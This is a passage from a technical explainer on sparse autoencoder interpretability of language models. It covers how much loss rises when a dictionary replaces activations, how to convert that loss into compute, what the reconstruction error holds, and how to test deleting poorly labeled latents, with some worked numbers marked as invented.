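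Gao and colleagues report in a footnote, "for completeness", that the same autoencoder's loss recovered is 98.2%, measured against zero ablation. In the main text, they describe the compute comparison as more natural. They don't cite Greenblatt for the idea there, though in the acknowledgments they thank both Greenblatt and Shlegeris for discussions.

The two GPT-4 figures are compatible on the invented curve, where the spliced run recovers 98.2% of the loss and keeps 11% of the compute. GPT-4's actual losses can't be inferred from the invented numbers, but for any model on such a curve that keeps 10% of its compute, the formula gives $D/R = 10^a - 1$. With an exponent $a$ between 0.10 and 0.20, splicing would have increased the reducible loss by between 26% and 58%.

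OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, says the resulting performance is equivalent to that of a model trained with "roughly 10x less compute". It lists this as a limitation because it is evidence that the autoencoder misses some of GPT-4's behavior. OpenAI thought researchers might need billions or even trillions of latents to fully map the concepts in a leading model.

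Gao and colleagues kept every latent, whether or not anyone could say what it was for, and deleted only the error term, so the 10% figure does not measure how much of GPT-4 people can interpret. It is comparable to the spliced run in the invented example, not to the labeled-only or simulated runs. OpenAI reports that many of the latents were active with no clear pattern, or were sometimes active on text unrelated to the concept they usually seemed to encode. Deleting the latents without usable labels would probably have raised the loss further and brought the fraction below 10%, but the experiment does not show by how much. Only 7% of the 16 million latents were dead, meaning inactive throughout 10 million tokens, so removing those would have made little difference.

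The passages were also short, at 64 tokens (roughly 50 English words) in all of the paper's experiments. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviors to appear. GPT-4 cannot use a detail from several pages earlier, for example, so the test leaves out some of what distinguishes it from weaker models. The fraction could be lower on long documents if the autoencoder is worse at reconstructing the information such tasks require, or higher if splicing does little damage to those abilities.

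"Equivalent" here means only that the average loss is the same. GPT-4 with spliced activations may make quite different mistakes from an ordinary model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. For example, it may still reproduce facts that the other model cannot.

### Matching against training checkpoints

A simpler method needs no fitted curve. Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. A researcher can look for the checkpoint with the same loss as the spliced model. If that checkpoint is from 20% of the way through training, the compute-equivalent fraction is 20%.

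*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses this method under the name "pretraining compute recovered". The paper splits a model's weights, instead of its activations, into many small components, then tests how well the model predicts text when masks turn some of them down or off. The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats, and the decomposed versions had losses between 2.72 and 3.02, depending on the masks. The decomposition also has a leftover component, trained to matter as little as possible. With this component off and all the others fully on, the model recovered about 82% of the pretraining compute.

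The 82% cannot be ranked against GPT-4's 10%, because the two experiments decompose different things in different models. Neither experiment selects components by whether they have labels. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also notes that few papers report this measure, which makes comparison with other methods difficult. One that does is by Paulo and Belrose, who matched their rewritten Pythia model to a checkpoint trained on 10–15% of the training text.

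Checkpoint matching uses models with the same architecture, tokenizer and training data as the original, and it doesn't require estimating an exponent or an irreducible loss. Anyone can test the checkpoints if the developer has released them. However, a checkpoint is not the model that the developer would have produced with a smaller budget, for two reasons.

The first is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it over the course of training. While it is high, the weights keep overshooting good values, and the loss drops as the rate falls and the weights settle. A developer who planned to stop at 20% of the compute would have lowered the rate by then. The checkpoint at 20% of a full run comes before this drop, so its loss is higher than that of a finished model trained with the same compute. The spliced model therefore matches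 a later checkpoint than it should, and the fraction comes out too high.

The second reason is model size. With a tenth of the compute, a developer would normally train a smaller model, because a large one would be trained on too little text. A checkpoint from a tenth of the way through training has the full number of parameters but has been trained on only a tenth of the text. Its loss is therefore higher than the best achievable with that compute, which also makes the fraction too high.

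The invented example can show roughly how large these effects are. Suppose the reducible loss has two parts, one that falls as the number of parameters $N$ grows and one that falls as the number of training tokens $T$ grows:

$$L(N,T) = E + B\,N^{-0.3} + G\,T^{-0.3}$$

Compute $C$ is roughly proportional to $N \times T$. For a given $C$, the reducible loss is lowest when its two parts are equal, and it then falls as $C^{-0.15}$, as on the original curve. For the unmodified model, each part is 0.15 nats.

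At a fixed model size, only the part of the loss that depends on training tokens can change. To reach the spliced model's loss, it must rise from 0.15 to 0.27 nats, a factor of 1.8. This happens at $1.8^{-1/0.3}$, or 14%, of the training tokens, compared with 11% when the size can change as well. If an unfinished learning-rate schedule adds 0.03 nats to each checkpoint's loss, the spliced model instead matches the checkpoint at 21% of the tokens.

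| Run | Finished models of the best size | Finished models of the original size | Checkpoints with unfinished decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spliced | 11% | 14% | 21% |
| Labeled-only | 1.0% | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| Simulated | 0.07% | 0.47% | 0.54% |

The learning rate causes most of the difference for the spliced run. Model size causes most of it for the simulated run, whose fraction is about eight times too high.

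The learning rate is an even bigger problem when the extra loss is very small. If splicing adds 0.01 nats and the unfinished schedule adds 0.03, no checkpoint can match the spliced model until the learning rate has dropped substantially, so the result depends largely on when the developer lowered it. High fractions read from a training curve, such as the 82% above, are the most sensitive to this timing, though how sensitive depends on that model's schedule.

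Researchers can correct for the learning rate by training a checkpoint briefly while lowering the rate to its final value. This takes a small part of the compute of a full run. Correcting for size requires fully trained models of several sizes, so it takes most of the compute that Conmy objected to.

### Which models to compare with

Even with finished models, the converted training budget depends on which models count as ordinary. This choice made only a small difference for the invented model, because its size and its amount of training text were well matched. Many real models are smaller than the optimum for their training budget and are trained on much more text, because a small model takes less compute to run.

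Suppose that a model of this kind also has a reducible loss of 0.30 nats, but that 0.25 of it comes from the limited number of parameters and only 0.05 from the limited amount of text. Splicing again adds 0.12 nats. The same formula for loss gives four different fractions:

| Reference models | Compute-equivalent fraction |
|---|---|
| The best model for each budget | 1.5% |
| The original size, trained on less text | 1.7% |
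| The best model for each budget, relative to the untouched model's own score | 11% |
| Smaller models, trained on the original amount of text | 27% |

The first and third rows use the same reference models. The untouched model was trained inefficiently. A developer could have reached the same loss with 14% of the compute by training a larger model on less text, so the untouched model scores 14% by the first row's standard. The spliced model scores 1.5% by that standard, which is 11% of the untouched model's score, as shown in the third row.

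The 1.7% in the second row is low because this model had seen so much text that most of its training barely improved the loss. Stopping much earlier would have raised the loss by only 0.12 nats. Comparing it with smaller models trained on the same text gives 27%, because the number of parameters limits this model's performance, and using fewer raises the loss quickly.

All four are valid. The first measures how little compute someone would need to train a model as good as the spliced one from scratch. The second measures how much of its own training the model has in effect lost. The last is the easiest to calculate when a developer has released models of different sizes trained on the same text. But readers could form opposite impressions of the same dictionary depending on whether they see only "27%" or only "1.7%".

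Gao and colleagues' main text doesn't specify how they got the 10% figure for GPT-4, referring only to "a language model of comparable downstream loss". They had suitable reference models, since they also trained autoencoders on a series of models of increasing size that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. The 10% could come from that series, from a fitted curve or from checkpoints of GPT-4 itself. If it came from checkpoints with an unfinished learning-rate schedule, a finished model could have reached the same loss with less than 10% of the compute.

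## What is lost when the dictionary's error term is dropped?

The 10% figure for GPT-4 comes from a spliced run, which deletes the error term and keeps every latent. With open models, anyone can measure the extra loss from this step, decompose the error and try to reduce the loss. The loss could rise because the error term holds information that later layers need, or because the reconstruction is an unusual vector that those layers process poorly. In the second case, the extra loss would make the dictionary look less complete than it is.

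### Splicing costs in nine models

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan measured how much dropping the error term increases the loss of nine models, using the same procedure for each. They trained a TopK dictionary on the residual stream at each model's middle layer, using 5 million tokens from Wikipedia articles. Each dictionary has four latents for every number in the activation and keeps 64 of them active per token. They then spliced the dictionary into the model and measured the extra loss over about 18,000 next-token predictions. The table shows this extra loss, the effect of a correction called bypass (described below), and how much of the activations' variance lies along a single dominant direction.

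| Model | Normal loss (nats) | Extra loss | Extra loss with bypass | Reduction | Variance in dominant direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8% | 97% |
| Pythia-70M | 4.540 | 0.176 | 0.175 | 1% | 82% |
| Pythia-160M | 3.953 | 0.159 | 0.147 | 8% | 93% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.190 | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10% | 96% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 | 11% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3% | 97% |
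| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 44% | 99.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 | 5% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 3% | 69% |

GPT-2's loss rises by 0.081 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 8%. Pythia-6.9B's rises by 0.238 nats, which lowers it by about 21%. The increase doesn't follow model size or the size of the dictionary's error. Llama-3.1-8B is larger than Pythia-6.9B, but its loss rises much less. Outside the dominant direction, the dictionary for Pythia-70M misses 11% of the variance and the one for GPT-2 misses 14%, yet splicing raises Pythia-70M's loss by more than twice as much.

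Each figure comes from one dictionary, and a different setup can change it a lot. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, by Braun, Taylor and colleagues, reports an extra loss of 0.145 nats for GPT-2 small with about 69 active latents per token. That is nearly twice the extra loss Delisle and Tan found, even though the dictionary started with 46,080 latents, 15 times as many as theirs. The two experiments differ in dictionary design, training text, site (by one layer) and passage length. Braun and colleagues trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, while Delisle and Tan cut theirs off at 128.

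### Massive activations and the bypass

Part of the performance loss in some models comes from massive activations, very large values that put most of the variance along one direction. Early MLPs write these values into the residual stream at certain tokens. The values turn those tokens into attention sinks, which other positions attend to largely regardless of the text's content.

A dictionary could represent this direction with one latent that points along it. TopK training doesn't favor this solution, because several partly aligned latents can represent the direction equally well if their other components cancel. Suppose the dominant direction is $v$, the activation along it is 1,000, and $u$ is an unrelated direction. Two latents that write $v+u$ and $v-u$, each with an activation of 500, add up to exactly $1{,}000\,v$. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles, and found between 38 and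 106 of them in each model they examined.

Tiles use up the budget of active latents. On tokens with massive activations, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the dictionaries for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, which left almost none to represent the rest of the activation.

The bypass takes this direction out of the dictionary's hands. With $\mu$ for the average activation and $v$ for a unit vector along the dominant direction, the later layers receive

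$$\hat{x} = \mu + \text{SAE}\big((x-\mu) - c\,v\big) + c\,v, \qquad c = v^{\top}(x-\mu)$$

The dictionary is trained on activations without the dominant component, and the exact component $c\,v$ goes back in afterwards.

The benefit of bypass depends on how often the dictionary was wasting latents. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an average of 27 of the 64 active latents were aligned with the dominant direction even on ordinary tokens, compared with about three in GPT-2 and one in Pythia-1.4B. Bypass reduced Qwen's error in all other directions by 34% and its splicing cost by 44%. The gain came from freeing latents rather than from adding the number $c$, since the dictionary kept 99% of the improvement in reconstruction when it used only 63 active latents to keep the total at 64. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose massive activations are mostly at the first token, the tiles are active almost only there. Nearly all the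 active latents were already available at other tokens, which probably explains why bypass reduced the splicing cost by only 3%.

Bypass complicates a test of labeled latents, because $c$ comes directly from the model and, like a transcoder's skip term, has no label. The contribution of $c$ needs to be reported separately, especially since Qwen's predictions depend heavily on it.

But without bypass, tiles can distort the same test. In the example above, deleting one latent leaves $500\,v \pm 500\,u$, and nothing cancels the unwanted $u$ term. Delisle and Tan deleted only the part of each important latent that lies outside the dominant direction, and this alone caused 88–100% of the average damage in four models. Tiles also vary between training runs. Of the 50 GPT-2 latents whose deletion raised the loss most, about 47 had no close match in a dictionary trained from different random weights.

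Their labels are also poor. For the 100 most important latents in Pythia-1.4B, one pair of explainer and scorer models scored 0.55 at using the labels to tell active passages from inactive ones, where guessing scores 0.50. The bypass dictionary scored 0.73. A labeled-only run could therefore delete many tiles and show a large loss that has little to do with unnamed concepts.

### What the error contains

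Even with bypass, the nine dictionaries left between 11% and 28% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what such errors consist of, using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a matrix $M$ that predicts the error from the original activation as well as any linear map can, and split the error in two:

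$$\varepsilon(x) = \underbrace{M x}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{\varepsilon(x) - M x}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

If the model represents a concept as a direction and the dictionary has no latent for it, that direction should appear in the error whenever it appears in the activation. A linear map can then predict that part of the error from the activation. It should predict mistakes such as activating the wrong latent poorly, because they depend on thresholds and on which other latents are active.

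About half of the error was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. For most dictionaries, a linear function of the activation explained 70–95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Larger dictionaries also had large errors mainly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

Engels and colleagues divided the linear error further by comparing dictionaries of increasing width (total number of latents) at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, each with about 60 active latents per token. The linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. They attribute the shrinking part to absent features, meaning directions that the smaller dictionaries had not learned. When they extended the trend to unlimited width, the total error leveled off above the nonlinear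 error, so some linear error would remain.

| Part of the error | How to identify it | Expected effect of a wider dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Linearly predictable, and shrinks as latents are added | Removes it gradually |
| Remaining linear error | Linearly predictable, but left over when the trend is extended | Little or none |
| Nonlinear error | Not linearly predictable from the activation | Little or none in the middle layers tested |

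Wider dictionaries would therefore remove only part of the extra loss. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstruction, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of the part they restored. The two parts were about equally large in a dictionary with about 16,000 latents at this layer. If the proportionality holds, removing all the linear error would still leave around half of the extra loss.

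This forecast extrapolates a trend for dictionaries with a fixed number of active latents. Allowing more active latents reduces the nonlinear error, but each token then takes more latents to explain. In some other layers, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat as the dictionaries grew.

The cause of the nonlinear error is less clear. Engels and colleagues suspect that the dictionary itself introduces most of it, by getting directions and activation strengths slightly wrong. To test whether a better encoder would help, they kept the decoder's directions and used a slower search to choose latents for each activation. This lowered the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear error, so the encoder's choice of latents is unlikely to be the main cause. They could predict only 4–14% of the nonlinear error from the dictionary outputs of the previous layer's components.

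The nonlinear error may still contain undiscovered features. Engels and colleagues trained a new dictionary on each part of the error. The one for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its labels scored about five percentage points lower. Both differences are in the expected direction but modest.

The idea that absent features account for much of the linear error has stronger support. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models on about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. These dictionaries explained roughly 15–20% more variance than general-purpose dictionaries of the same size, and less of the remaining error was linearly predictable. We would expect this if a dictionary that covers fewer subjects can include latents for medical concepts that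 a general one leaves out. The improvement applies to medical text, so it doesn't show that a dictionary of the same size could cover everything the model knows.

### Are reconstruction errors unusually harmful?

A reconstruction might raise the loss because of which way its error points, regardless of what information is missing. In March 2024, Gurnee, in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, tested this by comparing reconstruction errors with random errors of the same size. For each activation $x$ in GPT-2 small, the experiment used two replacements:

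1. The dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, at some distance $d$ from $x$.
2. A point at the same distance $d$ from $x$, in a random direction.

If only the size of the error mattered, the dictionary's reconstructions and random points with the same size of error would change the model's predictions equally. Over 2 million tokens, reconstructions in the residual stream produced a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as the random points did, depending on the layer. For dictionaries trained on the attention heads' outputs, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7.

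Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. The first is that dictionaries of this type tend to produce vectors that are too short, but shortening the original activation by the same amount barely affected the predictions. The second is that the dictionary could make similar mistakes at neighboring tokens, which might compound, while random errors are independent. But when Gurnee changed the activation at only one token, the reconstruction still harmed the prediction at that token more than twice as much as the random point did.

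The result suggested a serious flaw in dictionaries, but Gurnee and several readers wondered whether the random direction was a fair comparison. In GPT-2 small's residual stream, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction that later layers use. The random error is spread thinly over all 768 dimensions, so most of it may have little effect on the model. A reconstruction error is more likely to lie along directions that matter. One reader argued that the gap might be a good sign, because a dictionary with the right directions but the wrong strengths would make this kind of error. Gurnee replied that if this were the cause, reconstructions would be consistently harmful, but in one sample many did about as much damage as random errors and many others were very bad.

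In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (October 2024), Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment with more realistic errors. They took the difference between two real activations from unrelated text and scaled it to the size of the reconstruction error. If activations are sums of feature directions, this difference is also a sum of feature directions, some with negative weights. They made a second version from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones.

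The original gap reappeared with purely random directions. With either of the realistic errors, the KL divergence was generally much closer to the reconstruction's, and nearly the same at layer 6. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim do not explain why. These results suggest that reconstruction errors in GPT-2 small are about as harmful as other errors of the same size in directions where activations naturally vary.

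The comparison doesn't show how much of the damage comes from missing information. Adding a difference between two unrelated activations mostly leaves the original information in place and adds false information, which Li and Janson would call spoofing. Spoofing alone can therefore do about as much damage as a reconstruction error of the same size, but deleting useful information could do that much damage too.

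### Evidence for missing information and for unusual input

Moving the error term from one sentence to another can test whether it holds information. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report of preliminary results from an AI Safety Camp project, studies how Gemma-2 2B chooses between singular and plural verbs. For example, after "The girls that the assistants hate", the verb should agree with "girls". The project replaced error terms with those from a matching sentence whose subject had the other grammatical number. For some error terms, this replacement alone made the other verb form more likely. An error term that only kept the activation looking normal should not favor one verb form over the other, so these errors probably carried information about the subject.

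The project also found that replacing the error terms with their averages did far more damage in the residual stream than in the outputs of MLPs and attention layers. This fits Gurnee's smaller ratios for attention outputs. A residual-stream dictionary has to reconstruct everything earlier layers wrote, so its errors affect all the information the model holds about the text at that layer.

Other evidence suggests that reconstructions could also be unusual inputs. Small changes to a real activation in GPT-2 barely affect the predictions until they reach a certain size, as if each activation sat on a plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) built artificial activations by adding up latents. Matching the statistics and geometry of real combinations of latents made these activations behave more like real ones, but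 they still lacked the plateaus. A sum of latents can therefore leave the model less tolerant of small errors. This evidence is indirect, because a reconstruction stays close to a particular real activation and these artificial activations did not.

A reader of the AI Safety Camp report proposed a more direct test, restoring only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the error to see which one repairs the model's choice of verb. If only the nonlinear part repaired it, the error term might mainly be keeping the input normal. But the reader agreed that the effect of swapping error terms between sentences makes this explanation much weaker.

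### Training the dictionary on the model's predictions

Ordinary training penalizes errors of the same size equally. End-to-end training keeps the model's weights fixed and trains the dictionary to minimize KL divergence. Braun and colleagues compared the two methods on GPT-2 small, along with their variant that also matches activations in later layers. The table gives the extra loss for dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents, with those numbers in parentheses.

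| Site in GPT-2 small | Ordinary training | End-to-end | End-to-end, matching later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | 0.101 (18) | 0.043 (19) | 0.039 (18) |
| Layer 6 | 0.228 (43) | 0.099 (40) | 0.124 (37) |
| Layer 10 | 0.202 (75) | 0.131 (62) | 0.144 (70) |

End-to-end training removed 57% of the extra loss at layers 2 and 6, and 35% at layer 10. Training the ordinary dictionary on twice as much data or enlarging it by two-thirds made no noticeable difference, so the improvement comes from the change of objective, not just the additional compute.

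The end-to-end dictionary reconstructs activations less accurately than the ordinary one, even though the model predicts better with it. Its errors seem to lie in directions that have little effect on GPT-2's predictions. When Lee and Heimersheim pushed activations further along these error directions, the predictions changed little at first, then sharply at a distance of about 50. For comparison, two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average.

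The plain end-to-end method has two problems that the loss doesn't measure. Two training runs with different random starting weights produced quite different latents, and activations in later layers were much further from the originals than with an ordinary dictionary. Apparently, many sets of latents can lead to similar predictions through different activations in later layers. The variant that matches later layers largely avoided both problems, though its loss was slightly higher at layers 6 and 10. Its labels scored as well as those of ordinary dictionaries with similar numbers of active latents.

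Much of the improvement takes little extra compute. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained dictionaries in the ordinary way and switched to a mixture of KL divergence and squared error for only the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20–50% of the extra loss in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. In Gemma-2-2B, it did at least as well as using the mixture from the start at most levels of sparsity, but worse with only 20 active latents.

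Karvonen also tried other repairs, such as small corrections to the dictionary's output and changes to the language model. Each helped alone but added very little after the short fine-tuning, which suggests that they all correct the same error. Even a rank-2 adjustment, one of the smallest possible changes to the dictionary's weight matrices, achieved more than half the benefit. A change that small could not supply thousands of missing latents, so a substantial part of the extra loss in these dictionaries seems to come from a simple, systematic distortion.

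The dominant direction is probably not the main cause of the performance loss here. Letting it bypass the dictionary reduced the performance lost to splicing by only 5% in Gemma-2-2B and 8% in Pythia-160M, though those dictionaries were smaller than Karvonen's.

Fine-tuning lowered the loss, but it improved some SAEBench results and worsened others. For dictionaries without TopK, single latents became better at detecting particular concepts, but deleting latents became less effective at removing a misleading association from a classifier.

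### Adapting the model to the dictionary

The alternative is to leave the dictionary alone and change the model. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, used low-rank adaptation, which adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix:

$$W' = W + AB$$

The matrices $A$ and $B$ are narrow, so they contain far fewer numbers than $W$. Chen, Engels and Tegmark froze the dictionary and the original weights, then trained only the corrections, again to match the untouched model's predictions. For Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, they used published dictionaries and corrected only the layers after the dictionary. Training on 15 million tokens closed 30–55% of the gap in loss, leaving 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The corrections were still improving when training stopped.

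The effect was much larger with several dictionaries in the model. Inserting seven into Llama-3.1-8B raised its loss to 7.83 nats, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.04% for the correct token. Adaptation lowered the loss to 2.78 nats, or about 6%. With three dictionaries, adaptation lowered the loss from 3.55 to 2.45 nats. In these runs, Chen and colleagues also adapted the layers before and between the dictionaries.

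Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference*, changed the model further. They wanted latents that researchers could alter one at a time without disturbing the others, so they trained a dictionary for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlapping directions. They then held those directions fixed while adapting the model and the dictionary's encoder on math problems. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, was about the same without the penalty as with it at any strength.

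Miller and colleagues trained the adapted model to predict the math text rather than to reproduce the original model's output, so it could have learned skills during adaptation that Gemma 2 2B didn't have. This accuracy therefore doesn't measure how much of Gemma's original ability survives splicing. The experiment shows that a model can do school mathematics when all the information at one layer passes through a dictionary with 20 active latents, but it doesn't show how the original model does it.

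### Why recovery by retraining is ambiguous

Training to match the original predictions only partly avoids this problem, because two models can make the same predictions in different ways. In the verb example, suppose the original Gemma gets the subject's number from the error term at the word "hate". Splicing deletes this information, and the model starts predicting the wrong verb. But the reconstruction at "girls" still indicates a plural subject, so an adapted attention head could learn to attend to that position instead. The loss would return to normal even though the dictionary still lacked the information the original model used.

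When only the layers after the dictionary change, they receive all their information about the text through the reconstructions, so adaptation can't restore anything that is missing from every reconstruction. The 30–55% that Chen and colleagues recovered must come from information the reconstructions still contained, apart from anything the corrections learned about text in general. The remaining loss comes partly from missing information and partly from corrections that need more training.

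We can't tell from the recovered share whether the information was in the right place but distorted, or whether the adapted layers worked it out from other evidence. Chen and colleagues found that adapting only the layer immediately after the dictionary gives much of the benefit. Together with Karvonen's rank-2 result, this makes distortion a plausible explanation for a large part of the recovery, but it doesn't prove it, because even a single layer has attention heads that can bring in information from other tokens.

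Adapting the earlier layers makes the result harder to interpret, because those layers can learn to write information in directions the dictionary already has, including information it would have missed in the original model. This may account for much of the improvement from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. A low loss then means that a similar model can work through these dictionaries. That could be useful to someone who wants a more interpretable model, but it is weaker evidence about the original model.

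The choice of repair also affects whether existing labels remain valid. Corrections applied after the dictionary don't change its input, so each latent is active on the same tokens as before and its label is as accurate as it was. Retraining the dictionary or adapting earlier layers can change when a latent is active, and the labels then need to be scored again before the latents count as labeled.

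## What is lost when the unlabeled latents are removed?

The next step after splicing is to delete the latents whose labels fail a test and measure how much further the loss rises. No published experiment appears to have done this in a language model using a threshold on label scores, though one may exist. Gao and colleagues instead used labels to predict activations. The closest experiments suggest that most poorly labeled latents matter little individually, but a small group of them could matter a great deal.

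### The threshold test

A direct version of the test has five steps:

1. Write a label for every latent and score it on text that the explainer did not get.
2. Choose a threshold, such as 80% accuracy on detection, and put every latent that scores below it in the unlabeled set $U$.
3. Splice the dictionary into the model with the latents in $U$ ablated, and measure the loss.
4. Repeat with other thresholds.
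5. Plot the loss against the share of the dictionary that remains.

One threshold is not enough, because small changes in scoring can move important latents across it. Delisle and Tan found that the average label score of the 100 most important latents in Pythia-1.4B rose from 0.55 to 0.67 when the explainer and scorer models swapped roles. With a threshold of 0.6, whether many of these latents stay could depend on which model explains and which scores.

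The scoring also needs to be repeated. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma 2 2B dictionary five times with different random draws, and the average label score barely changed (mean 0.839, standard deviation 0.004). But individual scores are less stable than the average, so the share of latents above a threshold could stay about the same while the specific latents that pass, and therefore the loss, change from run to run.

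### Why the share of latents misleads

Two dictionaries that each keep 80% of their latents can lose very different amounts of information, because some latents are active hundreds of times as often as others. If $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, a better measure is

$$\text{share of activity kept} = \frac{\sum_{i\in L}\omega_i}{\sum_{i}\omega_i}$$

Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active on a typical token. If 100 of the latents are dense, each active on 20% of tokens, they account for an average of 20 of those 64. Deleting only the dense latents would keep 99.4% of the dictionary but only 69% of the activity. Latents also differ in how strongly they activate, so a tester should also report how much the deletion increases the squared reconstruction error.

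Dense latents can fail a label test even when they have a clear function. In a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found a latent that is active on 16% of tokens and mainly affects the probabilities of words beginning with R. Of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 start with that letter. An explainer given only the preceding text would probably miss this pattern.

Sun and colleagues also tested the dense latents that seem to follow the topic of the current text. They amplified pairs of these latents and asked a language model to judge which latent's example passages the resulting text resembled. The judge rated at most about 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. This supports the idea that no fixed label fits these latents.

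Many dense latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions, one for each end of the same scale. If only one label in a pair passes, the labeled-only run keeps the information for only one end of the scale.

Small groups of latents other than the dense ones can also dominate the result. Delisle and Tan deleted every latent that was more than five times as aligned with the dominant direction of the residual stream as the median latent. The table shows four of their nine models. The percentages exclude latents active on fewer than about one token in a thousand.

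| Model | Latents deleted | Share of latents | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 114 | 1.3% | 0.59 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 141 | 2.8% | 7.72 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 352 | 3.7% | 1.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 9.5% | 2.63 |

Deleting under 3% of Qwen's latents raised its loss to roughly 10 nats, leaving the model barely able to predict text. Most of the increase came from losing the dominant direction, since removing only each latent's component along that direction added 6.11 nats. Delisle and Tan chose these latents by direction, not by label, but a label threshold could also remove many of them unless the dominant direction bypasses the dictionary.

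### Deleting half of a group can be worse than deleting all of it

The loss may not rise steadily as the threshold goes up, because some latents are tiles, which are each partly aligned with the dominant direction and rebuild it together. Suppose two tiles reconstruct a signal of size $a$ along that direction, and each is at an angle $\theta$ to it. Delisle and Tan calculate that deleting one tile leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, while deleting both leaves $a^2$. Deleting one is therefore worse whenever $\cos\theta$ is below 0.5. At $\cos\theta = 0.2$, which is within the range for GPT-2's tiles, deleting one leaves more than six times the squared error of deleting both.

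Raising the threshold could therefore lower the loss, if it removes the second latent of a pair when the first is already gone. For the same reason, the effects of deleting latents one at a time don't add up to the effect of deleting them together. In GPT-2, deleting each of the 50 most important latents separately adds a total of 4.83 nats to the loss. Deleting 455 latents at once, including nearly all of those 50, adds only 2.39 nats.

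### Controls

The loss curve alone is enough to measure how much performance the labeled latents retain. But deleting any large set of latents raises the loss, so testing whether latents with good labels matter more than latents without them requires random sets as controls. The numbers below extend the invented example.

| Latents deleted | Share of latents | Share of activity | Loss (nats per token) |
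|---|---|---|---|
| None (spliced run) | 0% | 0% | 3.12 |
| Those with labels below the threshold | 30% | 45% | 3.30 |
| Random set, matched in number | 30% | 30% | 3.22 |
| Random set, matched in number, frequency and contribution | 30% | 45% | 3.36 |

Removing the unlabeled latents raises the loss by 0.18 nats. Removing a random set with the same activity and the same contribution to the reconstruction raises it by 0.24 nats, so the unlabeled latents matter less than comparable latents. Removing a set matched only in number raises it by 0.10 nats, but the latents in that set are less active.

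Matching may be impossible for the densest latents if no latent of similar frequency has a good label. The tester can then run the experiment twice, once keeping the dense latents and once deleting them.

**Zero or mean ablation.** Mean ablation sets each unlabeled latent to its average activation $\bar z_i$, which is the same as deleting it and changing the dictionary's bias to

$$b' = b + \sum_{i\in U}\bar z_i\,d_i$$

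For a latent that is active on 0.2% of tokens with a strength of 10, the average is 0.02, so the choice between zero ablation and mean ablation hardly matters. For a latent active on half of all tokens at the same strength, the average is 5. Zero ablation then shifts the average activation that later layers receive, while mean ablation leaves it unchanged. Neither method passes on information about the text through the ablated latents, so a large difference between the two losses would suggest that the shift causes much of the increase in loss under zero ablation.

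The type of ablation can change which latents seem important. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much the loss rose when random values replaced their activations. Only 4% of the top 50 had a close match in a dictionary from another training run. When they instead changed each latent's strength only where it was already active, 83% of the top 50 had a match, so the two methods must have picked largely different latents.

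The loss added by deleting the unlabeled latents depends on whether the error term has already been removed, so a tester should measure it both ways. The measurement without the error term applies to a model running only on labeled latents. Keeping the error term shows how much the unlabeled latents contribute when the rest of the activation is intact.

### The closest experiments

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, ran a similar test but split latents by whether they reappear when the dictionary is retrained. They trained 96 dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries contained a latent with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5% did.

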